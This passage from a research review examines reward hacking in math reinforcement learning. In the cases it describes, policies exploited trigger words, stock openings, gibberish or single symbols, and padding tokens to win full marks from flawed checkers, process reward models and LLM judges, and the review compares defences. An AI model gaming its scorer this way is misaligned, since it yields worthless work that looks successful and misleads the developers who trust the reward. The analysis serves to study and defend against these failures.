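| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use displayed equations | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
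| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors reduced Qwen's performance by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. OLMo's may have dropped this much partly because training stopped after a fixed number of steps.

The checker that rejected displayed equations is the closest example of inconsistent scoring of equivalent solutions, because it gave correct solutions 0 for their layout alone. The models learned to avoid that layout and became almost as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker.

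The two trigger words had different effects, although each guaranteed full marks. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Accuracy stopped improving because nearly every solution already had full marks, so a correct answer earned nothing extra. With "python", the models learned a whole way of answering along with the word. Instead of doing the arithmetic, they wrote text that looked like a computer program, followed by an invented output.

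Egashira and colleagues defined a conditional advantage to predict which triggers do this. They standardised the true scores within each group and averaged them over the solutions that contain the trigger. A positive value means solutions with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained separate OLMo models with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, including these four.

| Trigger | Share of solutions at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
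| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rare ones mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct solutions, and accuracy then stalled.

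A scorer's initial error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. The one-sided tolerance probably taught them to give answers that were too high or too low.

Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers unreliable. When the trigger "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell, then started to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and accuracy rose nearly as fast as with a perfect checker.

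Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be the reason under the original definition, which uses the true scores and so doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. The average rewards explain it better. A wrong answer with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1. About a fifth of the answers were already correct at the start, so training had plenty of them to reinforce. Once a model got more than half of its ordinary answers right, doing the arithmetic earned a higher average reward than using the trigger. When the trigger works 80% of the time, the model has to reach 80% accuracy before this happens, which may be why training took so much longer.

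A preference for polished writing usually resembles the unreliable trigger more than the reliable one, because it raises the score without guaranteeing full marks. Correct solutions can then still score higher. But when every solution in a group is wrong, there is no correct solution to outscore the polished ones, and GRPO would enlarge even a small bonus for polish.

### Inconsistent scorers and reward hacking

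Almost any inconsistency makes a scorer hackable under the formal test of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to a correct solution A, 0.6 to an equivalent solution A1 and 0.2 to a wrong solution W. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and W 40% of the time averages 0.62, which beats the 0.60 of a policy that always writes A1 and is never wrong. The same construction works whenever two correct solutions get different scores and some wrong solution scores lower than both, as long as the policy writes the wrong solution rarely enough.

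But a hackable scorer doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In this example, a policy that always writes A scores 0.9, so the scores don't favour stopping at the mixture. The policy also has to produce the favoured feature before it can learn to exploit it. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, it never wrote "python", and the trigger had no effect. Gupta and Joshi cite another study that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

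Unequal scores for correct solutions can be useful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* gives a correct solution a higher reward if it differs in substance from the others in its group. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on four competition sets from 23.4% under ordinary GRPO to 26.9%. A version that rewarded unusual word sequences reached only 22.5%. The policy had learned to collect the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

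Reward hacking can also occur when a scorer treats equivalent solutions alike. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only whether a model's answer gave the right label for each example. Models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Wording and method also had no effect on scores from the arithmetic checker that accepted answers within 10% of the right one. That checker would have passed every consistency test described so far, but training against it left Qwen about 16 points less accurate than training against a perfect checker.

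## What happened when policies were trained against inconsistent scorers

Egashira and colleagues knew which errors their checker would make because they had planted them, but a developer who trains against an ordinary reward model has no list of the errors it will make. Tiwari and colleagues, who followed their rewording tests with two training runs, give the fullest account of what can happen when a policy is trained against a PRM.

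### Training against two process reward models

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general language model. Two runs trained it with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems, using PRM scores as the only reward. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and the other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Each PRM's step scores were combined as in the rewording tests.

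| PRM | Mean score during training | Right answers during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, 3–4% at best |
| Qwen 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

On 30 problems, 3–4% is about one problem.

The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate solutions with wrong reasoning, while the one trained against Qwen ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence makes no mathematical claim, so a PRM trained to locate the first wrong step has no error to penalize. Using the product, the mean or the last of the step scores would not have helped, because a one-step solution gets the same score under all three.

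In the Qwen collapse, the PRM gave full marks to a solution that never started. This is more a failure of sensitivity than a case of unequal scores for equivalent solutions. The Skywork run is closer to this report's question, because the policy gained at least some of its score through wording.

Conditions in both runs favoured hacking. If a policy solves 3% of its attempts, at least 78% of groups of eight solutions contain no correct one. In those groups, GRPO trains only on score differences between wrong solutions, and it enlarges those differences. Even a perfect answer checker would have taught this policy very little. Tiwari and colleagues also tested only one small policy and do not report repeated runs.

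Training can still harm a policy that already solves most of its problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Agrawal, Liu and Huang that used a PRM as the reward for whole solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

### Rewording the trained policy's solutions

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork policy's higher score came from wording. They had the trained policy solve 2025 AIME problems, which were not used in that training, and then reworded its solutions with the method from PRM-BiasBench. If the gain came from the content of the solutions, rewording should leave it intact.

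| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean Skywork score |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the mean score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and the remaining 57% to content.

The comparison lacks a control, because they did not reword the untrained policy's solutions. Rewording might lower this PRM's scores whatever the policy has learned, for example if GPT-4o's prose is less like the PRM's training data. It might also raise the untrained policy's scores by fixing clumsy writing. Estimates of how much of the gain depends on wording therefore vary a lot with what we assume about these effects.

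| Assumed effect of rewording on the untrained policy's solutions | Gain left after rewording both | Share of the gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises by 0.05 | 0.176 | 55% |
| No change | 0.226 | 43% |
| Falls by 0.02 | 0.246 | 38% |
| Falls by 26%, like the trained policy's | 0.291 | 26% |

The fall of 0.02 is the average that rewording caused for Skywork's larger PRM in PRM-BiasBench, so 38% is a reasonable guess, but the range is wide. For the share to be zero, rewording would have to lower the untrained policy's mean from 0.246 to 0.077. This seems unlikely, so wording probably accounted for part of the gain.

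The remaining 0.226, which survived rewording, is only loosely "content", because it came from something other than correct reasoning. The policy could solve almost none of the 2024 problems, and the 2025 problems are about as hard, so nearly all of its solutions must have been wrong both before and after training. A good scorer would have given them low scores throughout. The 0.226 could have come from the number of steps, the layout or the confident pursuit of a wrong approach, all of which a reworded solution keeps. Some of these are also matters of style, so 43% could be too low an estimate for style in the broad sense, even if it is too high for wording.

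GPT-4o is also more likely to correct errors by accident as it rewrites here, because wrong solutions contain more of them. These corrections would make the effect of wording look smaller than it was.

### Why the rewording test gave no warning

The loss of 0.169 after training doesn't contradict the average loss of 0.02 in PRM-BiasBench, because the two results come from different kinds of text.

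In ordinary solutions, wording that raises the score is about as common as wording that lowers it. Random rewording therefore raises some scores and lowers others, and the changes mostly cancel out. Training a policy against the scorer makes the score-raising wording more common. Once nearly all of the policy's solutions use it, random rewording can lower their scores but rarely raise them.

The loss seems too large for this to be the whole explanation. The standard deviation of the score change under rewording was 0.05 in PRM-BiasBench. If each wording adds an independent bonus to the score, that change is the difference between two bonuses, so a single bonus has a standard deviation of 0.05/√2, or about 0.035. The trained policy's average loss was 0.169, nearly five times that, while the best of 1,860 random wordings would be expected to earn a bonus of only about 3.4 standard deviations.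 So either the policy had come to write a kind of text that GPT-4o's rewordings of ordinary solutions never produce, or the scorer was less stable than the one in the rewording test.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the rewording test on Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM but trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A third experiment suggests that this difference matters. They took eight wrong AIME solutions and used the PRM's gradients to search for up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the score.

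| PRM | Score without extra tokens | Score with 100 optimized tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 |

The tokens that raised the small Skywork model's scores were typically connectives such as "Therefore" and pieces of formatting. They also raised its score on eight wrong solutions to new problems, from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's scores were much harder to inflate this way, and training against it might have gone better. That run would have been natural to report beside the rewording results.

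The gradient search failed to raise the scores from Qwen's PRM, yet the policy trained against that PRM collapsed faster. A solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. The search could only add tokens, which left the wrong steps in place, whereas the policy could omit them. The rewording edits don't remove content either, so neither test could have found this exploit. The search also ended with lower scores than the solutions had without the added tokens, so its failure may be due as much to a weak search as to a robust PRM.

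In their paper's plain-language summary, Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current graders act more like fluency detectors than reasoning checkers. That description fits the small Skywork model fairly well but fits Qwen's PRM poorly, because the PRM's score dropped sharply when a fluent solution no longer matched the numbers in the problem. The PRM's weakness was checking for errors but not for progress.

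### Answer checkers and their replacements

Answer checkers can be inconsistent too, when they treat equal answers unequally, and Huang and colleagues measured what that costs in training.

They started with static tests, collecting solutions to problems from four training sets and having GPT-4o label whether each final answer matched the reference. Human judgments agreed closely with these labels. Hugging Face's rule-based checker accepted 95% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers on the easiest set and 88% on the hardest, Skywork-OR1. The answers it accepted were almost always correct. Stronger models had more correct answers rejected, apparently because they solve problems whose answers can be written in more ways.

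To recover correct answers that the rules had rejected, Huang and colleagues had a language model recheck each rejection. They tried several such models and trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with each combination of rules and model. In the table, precision is the share of answers accepted by the second checker that were correct, and recall is the share of wrongly rejected answers that it accepted. The last two columns give the trained policy's average accuracy on six mathematical test sets at its best checkpoint. Its accuracy started at 41.0%.

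| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| General 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a checker | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% | 55.5% |
| General-verifier, a specialized 1.5B model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0% | 60.6% |

The rules alone did most of the work. Their inconsistency cost about two points, which a second checker could recover.

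The fine-tuned checker did better than the model it was tuned from in the static test, but worse when used to train a policy. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same solutions did not. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted. Accuracy later collapsed, but the 55.6% in the table does not reflect this because it comes from the best checkpoint.

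A more flexible checker treated equivalent answers more alike, but it also accepted answers that were not equivalent to any correct answer. Huang and colleagues tested how widespread this weakness is by giving various checkers empty, garbled or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned model accepted more of the empty symbols than its parent did (29.5% compared with 23.6%) but less of the gibberish (10.6% compared with 20.8%).

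These results don't explain why the policy exploited one checker and not the other. The parent was almost as easy to fool with symbols and easier to fool with gibberish, yet its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the parent's weaknesses, but both runs started from the same policy, and one found the exploit. That policy may have found it by chance. The prompts may also have mattered, because the fine-tuned checker's prompt included the problem and the two answers, whereas the parent's included only the answers.

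xVerify, a checker that outputs its verdict without first reasoning in text, did better on both counts. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most about 1% of the bad answers in the categories that Huang and colleagues highlight. When they trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

### A judge that accepted an opening line

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) came across the same failure by accident while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the problem, the reference answer and the policy's response, and answered yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing a stock opening of the kind that normally comes before a solution, and the judge kept accepting it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single phrase of this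 kind made up 94% of the policy's outputs.

This judge was good by the usual standard. Its verdicts agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and it was right on 94.3% of VerifyBench, a public test of such judges. Zhao and colleagues then took the problems in five test sets and gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening, as answers to them.

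| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Contentless responses accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 76.9% |
| General-verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% |

A scorer's agreement with people hardly predicts its result in the last column. The responses used to measure agreement were an ordinary language model's attempts to answer, so they probably contained few, if any, blank spaces or bare openings.

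Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted only 1.2% of bad answers on average, far below the 66.8%, but they used a different prompt. The prompt they describe for general models leaves out the problem and tells the judge to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the problem from their own prompt, the same judge's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a set of competition problems. One explanation is that a judge that sees the problem starts to solve it, arrives at the reference answer and credits the response with it. Resistance to such responses seems to depend on both the judge and its prompt, so we can infer little about one combination from a test of another.

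### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

Researchers had already noticed that reward models with high benchmark scores could give poor results in use. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, blamed the design of RewardBench, which pairs a correct human-written solution with one wrong solution from GPT-4. The human solutions are shorter and skip steps, so a reward model can often tell the two apart without checking the mathematics.

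In their replacement, RewardMATH, GPT-4 now rewrites the correct solution, which brings its style closer to that of the wrong ones. To get a problem right, the reward model now has to rank the correct solution above nine wrong ones written by various models.

*AceMath* (2024) notes that reward models could exceed 95% on RewardBench's version of these problems, while most managed only around 30% or less on RewardMATH. Much of this drop comes from having to beat nine wrong solutions instead of one. A model that beats each wrong solution 95% of the time, independently, beats all nine only 63% of the time. To reach 30%, it would need to win about 87% of the single comparisons. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because a model that loses to one wrong solution is more likely to lose to others. The fair comparison is therefore between 95% and something in the eighties or below, which is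 still a real decline but a smaller one than the benchmark scores show.

The more important test was whether benchmark scores predict what happens when someone optimizes against a reward model. Kim and colleagues used reward models to select from increasing numbers of solutions and looked for the point where adding more solutions stopped helping. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, a 1.4-billion-parameter Open Assistant model ranked near the top on RewardBench but scored below RewardBench's last-place model on RewardMATH. In best-of-N selection, the solutions it chose got worse quickly as N grew. Across models, higher RewardMATH scores went with less deterioration, while RewardBench scores had almost no relationship to it.

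InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked first on RewardMATH. When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats in reWordBench, a larger model from the same family was the one whose accuracy held up. These results cover only one model family, but they fit the idea that scorers that rely less on presentation are also harder to over-optimize.

The evidence for mathematics comes mainly from best-of-N, which selects among solutions the policy already writes. A benchmark of ordinary solutions should predict best-of-N results fairly well, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when a policy learns to write things no benchmark contains.

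### Do static tests predict training outcomes?

Earlier work on general reward models had already given reason to doubt that a reward model's results on held-out data reliably predict how well a policy trained against it will perform. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward model with the highest loss on held-out data was not over-optimized, while others with lower losses were. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained against it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

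Large differences in scorers' accuracy predict whether training improves a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy predicts less among the more accurate scorers. In another study they cite, replacing Math-Verify with xVerify, which is far more accurate in static tests, raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

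Tests with deliberately bad answers come closer to what a policy might try, but their record is mixed.

| Scorer | Result of the static attack | Result of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork PRM 1.5B | Easily fooled | Exploited |
| Qwen PRM 7B | Resisted | Exploited |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B checker | Fooled fairly often | Exploited |
| Its untrained parent | Fooled about as often | Not exploited |
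| General-verifier | Fooled fairly often | No hacking reported on Skywork-OR1 |
| xVerify 3B | Resisted | Not exploited |

Half of these predictions were right, which is what guessing would achieve. But six cases are far too few to tell whether the predictions are better than guessing, and the attacks differed.

A test like this can only find the exploits that it includes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes a case where the test included them all. Ray wrote two arithmetic checkers, a strict one and a faulty one that accepts any response whose first number is right. In a static test, the faulty checker accepted 83% of wrong responses. A simple search program, which kept and modified whichever response templates scored well, then reached a mean reward of 0.967 with the faulty checker, though only 15.4% of its responses were correct. With the strict checker, the mean reward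 and the fraction of correct responses were both 0.762. The static test predicted the outcome because it used templates similar to the search program's. A language model isn't limited to templates, and no test had included the empty sentence that the Qwen policy wrote.

The scorer's accuracy can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That comparison took place outside training, but a judge used in training would presumably also reject a smaller share of wrong solutions as the policy gets stronger.

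Even a perfect static test could not confidently predict the outcome of a single run. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy ten times against the same judge on competition mathematics, changing only the random seed. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Most of the results above come from one run per scorer, so some of the runs that went well may have done so by chance.

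No published study appears to have tested whether consistency scores in particular predict reward hacking. Such a test would need perhaps ten PRMs, several training runs with each, and a measurement before training of how much rewording changes each PRM's scores. Tiwari and colleagues come closest, but they used only two PRMs, and the size of one differed between the tests, so they could not measure a relationship.

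### Imperfect rewards that did little harm

Most imperfect scorers don't ruin the policy. The rule-based checker that Huang and colleagues used rejected many correct answers because of their form, but the policy still improved by 14 points. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that corrected such rejections during training, in which average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. This gain is close to the two points that Huang and colleagues gained with a second checker.

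Policies can also adapt to this kind of inconsistency. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their answers in a box because Math-Verify would otherwise reject them. Strictly speaking, these policies exploit the scorer's unequal treatment of equivalent solutions, but only the format of their answers changes.

How much a strict checker harms the trained policy depends on the problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with rule-based and model-based checkers. The choice of checker mattered a great deal when the answers were complex expressions and much less on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers. A number has few equivalent forms, so the checker has fewer chances to score equivalent answers differently.

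Scorers that accept wrong solutions can be harmless too, if the policy can't learn to produce the errors they accept. In a programming study cited by Gupta and Joshi, incomplete tests let wrong programs pass and raised the training reward by 8.4 points. Accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. Each gap in the tests was specific to one task, so the policy could not learn a general way to exploit them.

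However, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the reward was sound. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another explanation is that training strengthened habits the model already had. Most training studies in this area, including those of Tiwari and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, use Qwen models, so some of the apparent tolerance for bad rewards may not carry over to other policies. This problem affects the reassuring results more than the alarming ones, because a policy that has memorized the answers can hide the damage from a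 poor scorer but would not make a good scorer look exploitable.

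## Methods for making scores more consistent

The most direct way to make a reward model score equivalent solutions alike is to train it on pairs of them. Wu and colleagues paraphrased every response in a training set and penalized the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Their loss for each response is

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

where s is the target score of response y to prompt x, ỹ is the paraphrase, and α is the weight of the penalty, which they set to 10. For comparison, they trained another model that treats the paraphrase as one more example with the same target:

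(RM(x, y) − s)² + (RM(x, ỹ) − s)²

Suppose the target s for Solution A is 1, and the model gives A 0.9 and its rewording A1 0.6. With the penalty, the loss is 0.01 for A's error plus 0.90 for the disagreement. If A1 is instead added as training data, the loss is 0.01 + 0.16, the squared errors of the two scores. This loss equals 2(m − s)² + d²/2, where m is the mean of the two scores and d is their difference, so disagreement has only a quarter of the weight of an error in the mean. Both methods discourage disagreement, and the main difference is that the penalty does so much more strongly.

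The table shows ranking accuracy in reWordBench's Reasoning category, which combines mathematics and code.

| Training | Unedited | Edited | Drop, all edits | Drop, paraphrase | Drop, other edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Paraphrases as data | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The penalty reduced the overall drop by 4.9 points, of which 3.2 came from higher accuracy on edited items and 1.7 from lower accuracy on unedited items. On difficult chat prompts the drop roughly halved, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on unedited items. On safety prompts the model with the penalty was less accurate on both unedited and edited items.

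A model trained on paraphrases became more robust to every type of edit in this category except paraphrase. In ordinary chat, however, the drop under paraphrase shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points. The training data consisted of open-ended conversations, so the model may have learned which changes of wording don't matter in conversation, but not which ones don't matter in mathematics and code. Wu and colleagues give no separate figures for mathematics, so the improvement on other edits may have come mostly from code.

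The obvious next step is to train on paraphrased mathematical solutions, but a squared penalty on score differences is very sensitive to paraphrases that introduce errors. Suppose 93 of 100 pairs are valid and differ in score by 0.05, while in the other seven, the original is correct and scores 0.9, but the paraphrase contains an error and scores 0.2. Those seven pairs contribute about 94% of the total penalty, so training would mostly teach the model to ignore errors.

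Wu and colleagues also tested whether the penalty improves the responses a reward model selects. They sampled 64 responses to each of about 3,000 prompts, kept the one each of the two reward models scored highest, and asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare these choices. They also fine-tuned language models on the selected responses. The model with the penalty won up to 59% of the comparisons. This gain is modest but useful, though the judge also wrote the training paraphrases, so its preferences may partly match what the reward model learned from them. The comparisons also measured only the judge's preferences, so they don't show whether the penalty helps to select correct mathematics.

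A similar penalty for robot reward models came with a much larger improvement, though ordinary training on labeled recordings probably explains most of it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* adds the variance of the scores across rewordings of the goal to the training loss. For the most heavily reworded goals, the share of recordings that received both a failing and a passing score fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. However, the 20.0% appears to be for a general model with no reward training. A dedicated reward model of the same size, trained without the penalty, had a rate of 8.6%.

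### Averaging over several rewordings

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can score several rewordings of each solution and average the results. If the effects of wording are independent and have variance σ_w², averaging k versions reduces this variance to σ_w²/k. In the earlier example with 4 correct solutions among 64, a wrong solution became as likely to win as a correct one when the standard deviation of the wording effect reached about 0.155. Averaging each original with three rewordings would halve this standard deviation, so it could reach about 0.31 for a single version before a wrong solution became as likely to win.

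This method requires 192 rewrites and 256 scores instead of 64 scores. Rewording only the few highest-scoring candidates would take much less computation, and those are the ones most likely to rank highly because of lucky wording.

In practice the effects won't be independent, because one model's rewordings tend to share a style. If the correlation between them is c, the variance of the average is

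σ_w² · (c + (1 − c)/k)

With c at 0.5, averaging four versions reduces the standard deviation by only 21%, and averaging more versions can never reduce it by more than 29%. Averaging also does not remove any preference that all the versions trigger, such as one for pairing over the formula.

Averaging can also introduce errors. If one of three rewordings accidentally corrects W, the four scores might be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.375, nearly twice the 0.2 that W should get. The mean also doesn't show how much the scores vary, since 0.5 can come from four scores of 0.5 or from two zeros and two ones. Reporting the spread next to the mean would solve this without any extra scoring.

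No published study appears to have tested this kind of averaging on mathematical solutions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* averaged scores over five rewordings of each goal in the robot tests. This reduced contradictions and errors for all five models, but a noticeable share of contradictions remained.

The same paper offers some evidence that consistent scorers select better. Three models with nearly the same average error each chose among 20 recordings per task. The model that contradicted itself on 60.7% of recordings chose ones with an average true progress of 3.22 on a five-point scale. The average was 3.74 for the model that contradicted itself on 30.0% and 3.98 for the one that did so on 16.4%. Random choice would give 3.16 and perfect choice 4.56. These tests reworded the goal, which is like rewording a mathematical problem rather than its solution, so the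 size of the benefit may not carry over.

Consistent scores were sometimes still inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was inconsistent on only 5.1% of recordings under the mildest rewordings, but its average scores were off by about a point.

### Rewriting solutions into a standard form

Another approach is to convert every solution to a standard form and score only that form. If two solutions have the same standard form, a deterministic scorer will give them the same score.

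Answer checkers already standardize final answers. *SuperRL* (2025) describes a typical checker, which converts fractions to decimals, tests whether expressions such as 2x + 4 and 4 + 2x are equal, and unifies variable names and units. If it finds no marked answer, it takes the last number in the text, which can create a new inconsistency. A correct solution that ends "the sum is 210, from ten pairs of 21" would get no credit, because the checker would extract 21. Unifying units could also hide an error if the problem asked for a particular unit.

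Having a language model recheck rejected answers takes extra time. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues' second checker made training take 25.7% longer. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which a small model was used only after a rejection, which added 6% to the time per training step.

Whole solutions are harder to standardize, because no fixed procedure turns every version of an argument into the same text. A language model could rewrite each solution in a common style, which requires one extra generation per candidate. The rewritten versions of A and A1 would probably be more alike than the originals, but not identical. Solutions A and B would remain different unless the rewriting model also changed the method, and then the scorer would no longer be scoring the submitted solution.

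As with paraphrases, the main danger is that rewriting may accidentally correct an error in the solution, which the scorer can't detect here because it never sees the original. Rewriting also removes any hesitation that might have helped an imperfect scorer recognize a wrong solution. Scoring both versions and having a person review solutions whose two scores differ widely would catch some of these cases.

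The closest test in mathematics is the writing-style test by Mao and colleagues. It suggests that standard forms do little to improve accuracy, but it didn't measure consistency.

### Removing a known preference

If developers know which trait of a response a reward model favors, they can try to remove its effect. *SteerRM* (2026) does this inside the reward model. It starts with pairs of responses that have the same content, one formatted with Markdown and the other in plain text. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, helps find the features that respond to the formatting. The method then suppresses those features whenever the model scores a response, without any retraining.

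In mathematics, the same approach might reduce a preference for boxed answers over answers under a heading. It requires a suitable autoencoder for the reward model, and someone must have already identified the bias. Suppressing a feature could also lower accuracy if the feature carries information about correctness as well as format.

*CoLD* applies a correction for length to mathematical PRMs. The simplest version subtracts an amount proportional to the number of tokens in each step. The full version also trains a second network to track length, and gives each step the score

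(r − c) · σ(b) − αℓ

where r is the PRM's score, b is the second network's output, σ is the sigmoid function, ℓ is the length of the step, and c and α are constants. Joint training also pushes the correlation between r and length towards zero.

The table shows results for best-of-16 selection on MATH-500, with solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| PRM and correction | Right answers | Average length of selected solutions |
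| --- | --- | --- |
| Base PRM, none | 44.8% | 556 tokens |
| Base PRM, simple penalty | 44.8% | 495 |
| Base PRM, full method | 49.2% | 313 |
| Qwen PRM, none | 45.0% | 595 |
| Qwen PRM, second network without joint training | 49.0% | 331 |

The gains are fairly large here. With solutions from two weaker models, the full method improved accuracy by only 0.2 and 1.0 points.

None of these results measures consistency. A PRM that selects shorter solutions may have lost a bias towards length or gained one against it, and accuracy could rise in either case if shorter candidates are more often correct. If the PRM was already neutral about length, the simple penalty guarantees unequal scores, because the longer of two equivalent wordings then scores lower. The Qwen PRM may have been neutral, since Tiwari and colleagues found that its scores fell only very slightly when they made steps wordier.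 Rescoring matched long and short versions with the corrected PRM would show whether the correction made its scores more consistent.

### Three defences tested on reworked solutions

Shihab and colleagues tested three simple defences on Math-Shepherd, the PRM whose correlation fell most when they reordered steps. They treated each defence mainly as a way to flag edited solutions.

One defence takes the minimum of the PRM's score and a judge's verdict, which is 1 or 0. This helps with scoring, because a padded wrong solution gets 0 whenever the judge detects the error. But the defence raises an alarm only if the minimum is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original solution. The alarm therefore misses every solution that the judge rejects, because the minimum is then 0, and every solution whose PRM score rose by 10% or less.

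Another defence abstains from scoring a solution when its score is unusual compared with those of 1,000 unedited solutions. It would miss most edited solutions because their scores are ordinary. For example, when two restatements raise W from 0.70 to 0.78, the new score is still ordinary. The published formula has a more basic fault. It abstains only on unusually low scores, so it can't respond to edits that raise a score.

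Length correction subtracts 0.02 from a solution's score for each step, and the alarm goes off if the corrected score rises by more than 10%. With this correction, padding W raises its score only from 0.64 to 0.68. The correction reduces the gain from padding, but it also keeps the rise below the alarm's threshold, which the uncorrected rise would have exceeded. Reordering doesn't change the number of steps, so the correction can't offset its effect.

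| Defence | Restatements flagged | Reorderings flagged | False alarms | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum with a judge | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Abstention | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Length correction | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an alarm separates edited solutions from unedited ones across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the alarm gives a random edited solution a higher suspicion score than a random unedited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

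An AUROC of 0.72 is better than guessing but too low to rely on. If one solution in ten were reordered, the best detector would correctly flag 3.4% of all solutions and wrongly flag 5.4%, so most of the solutions it flagged would not have been reordered.

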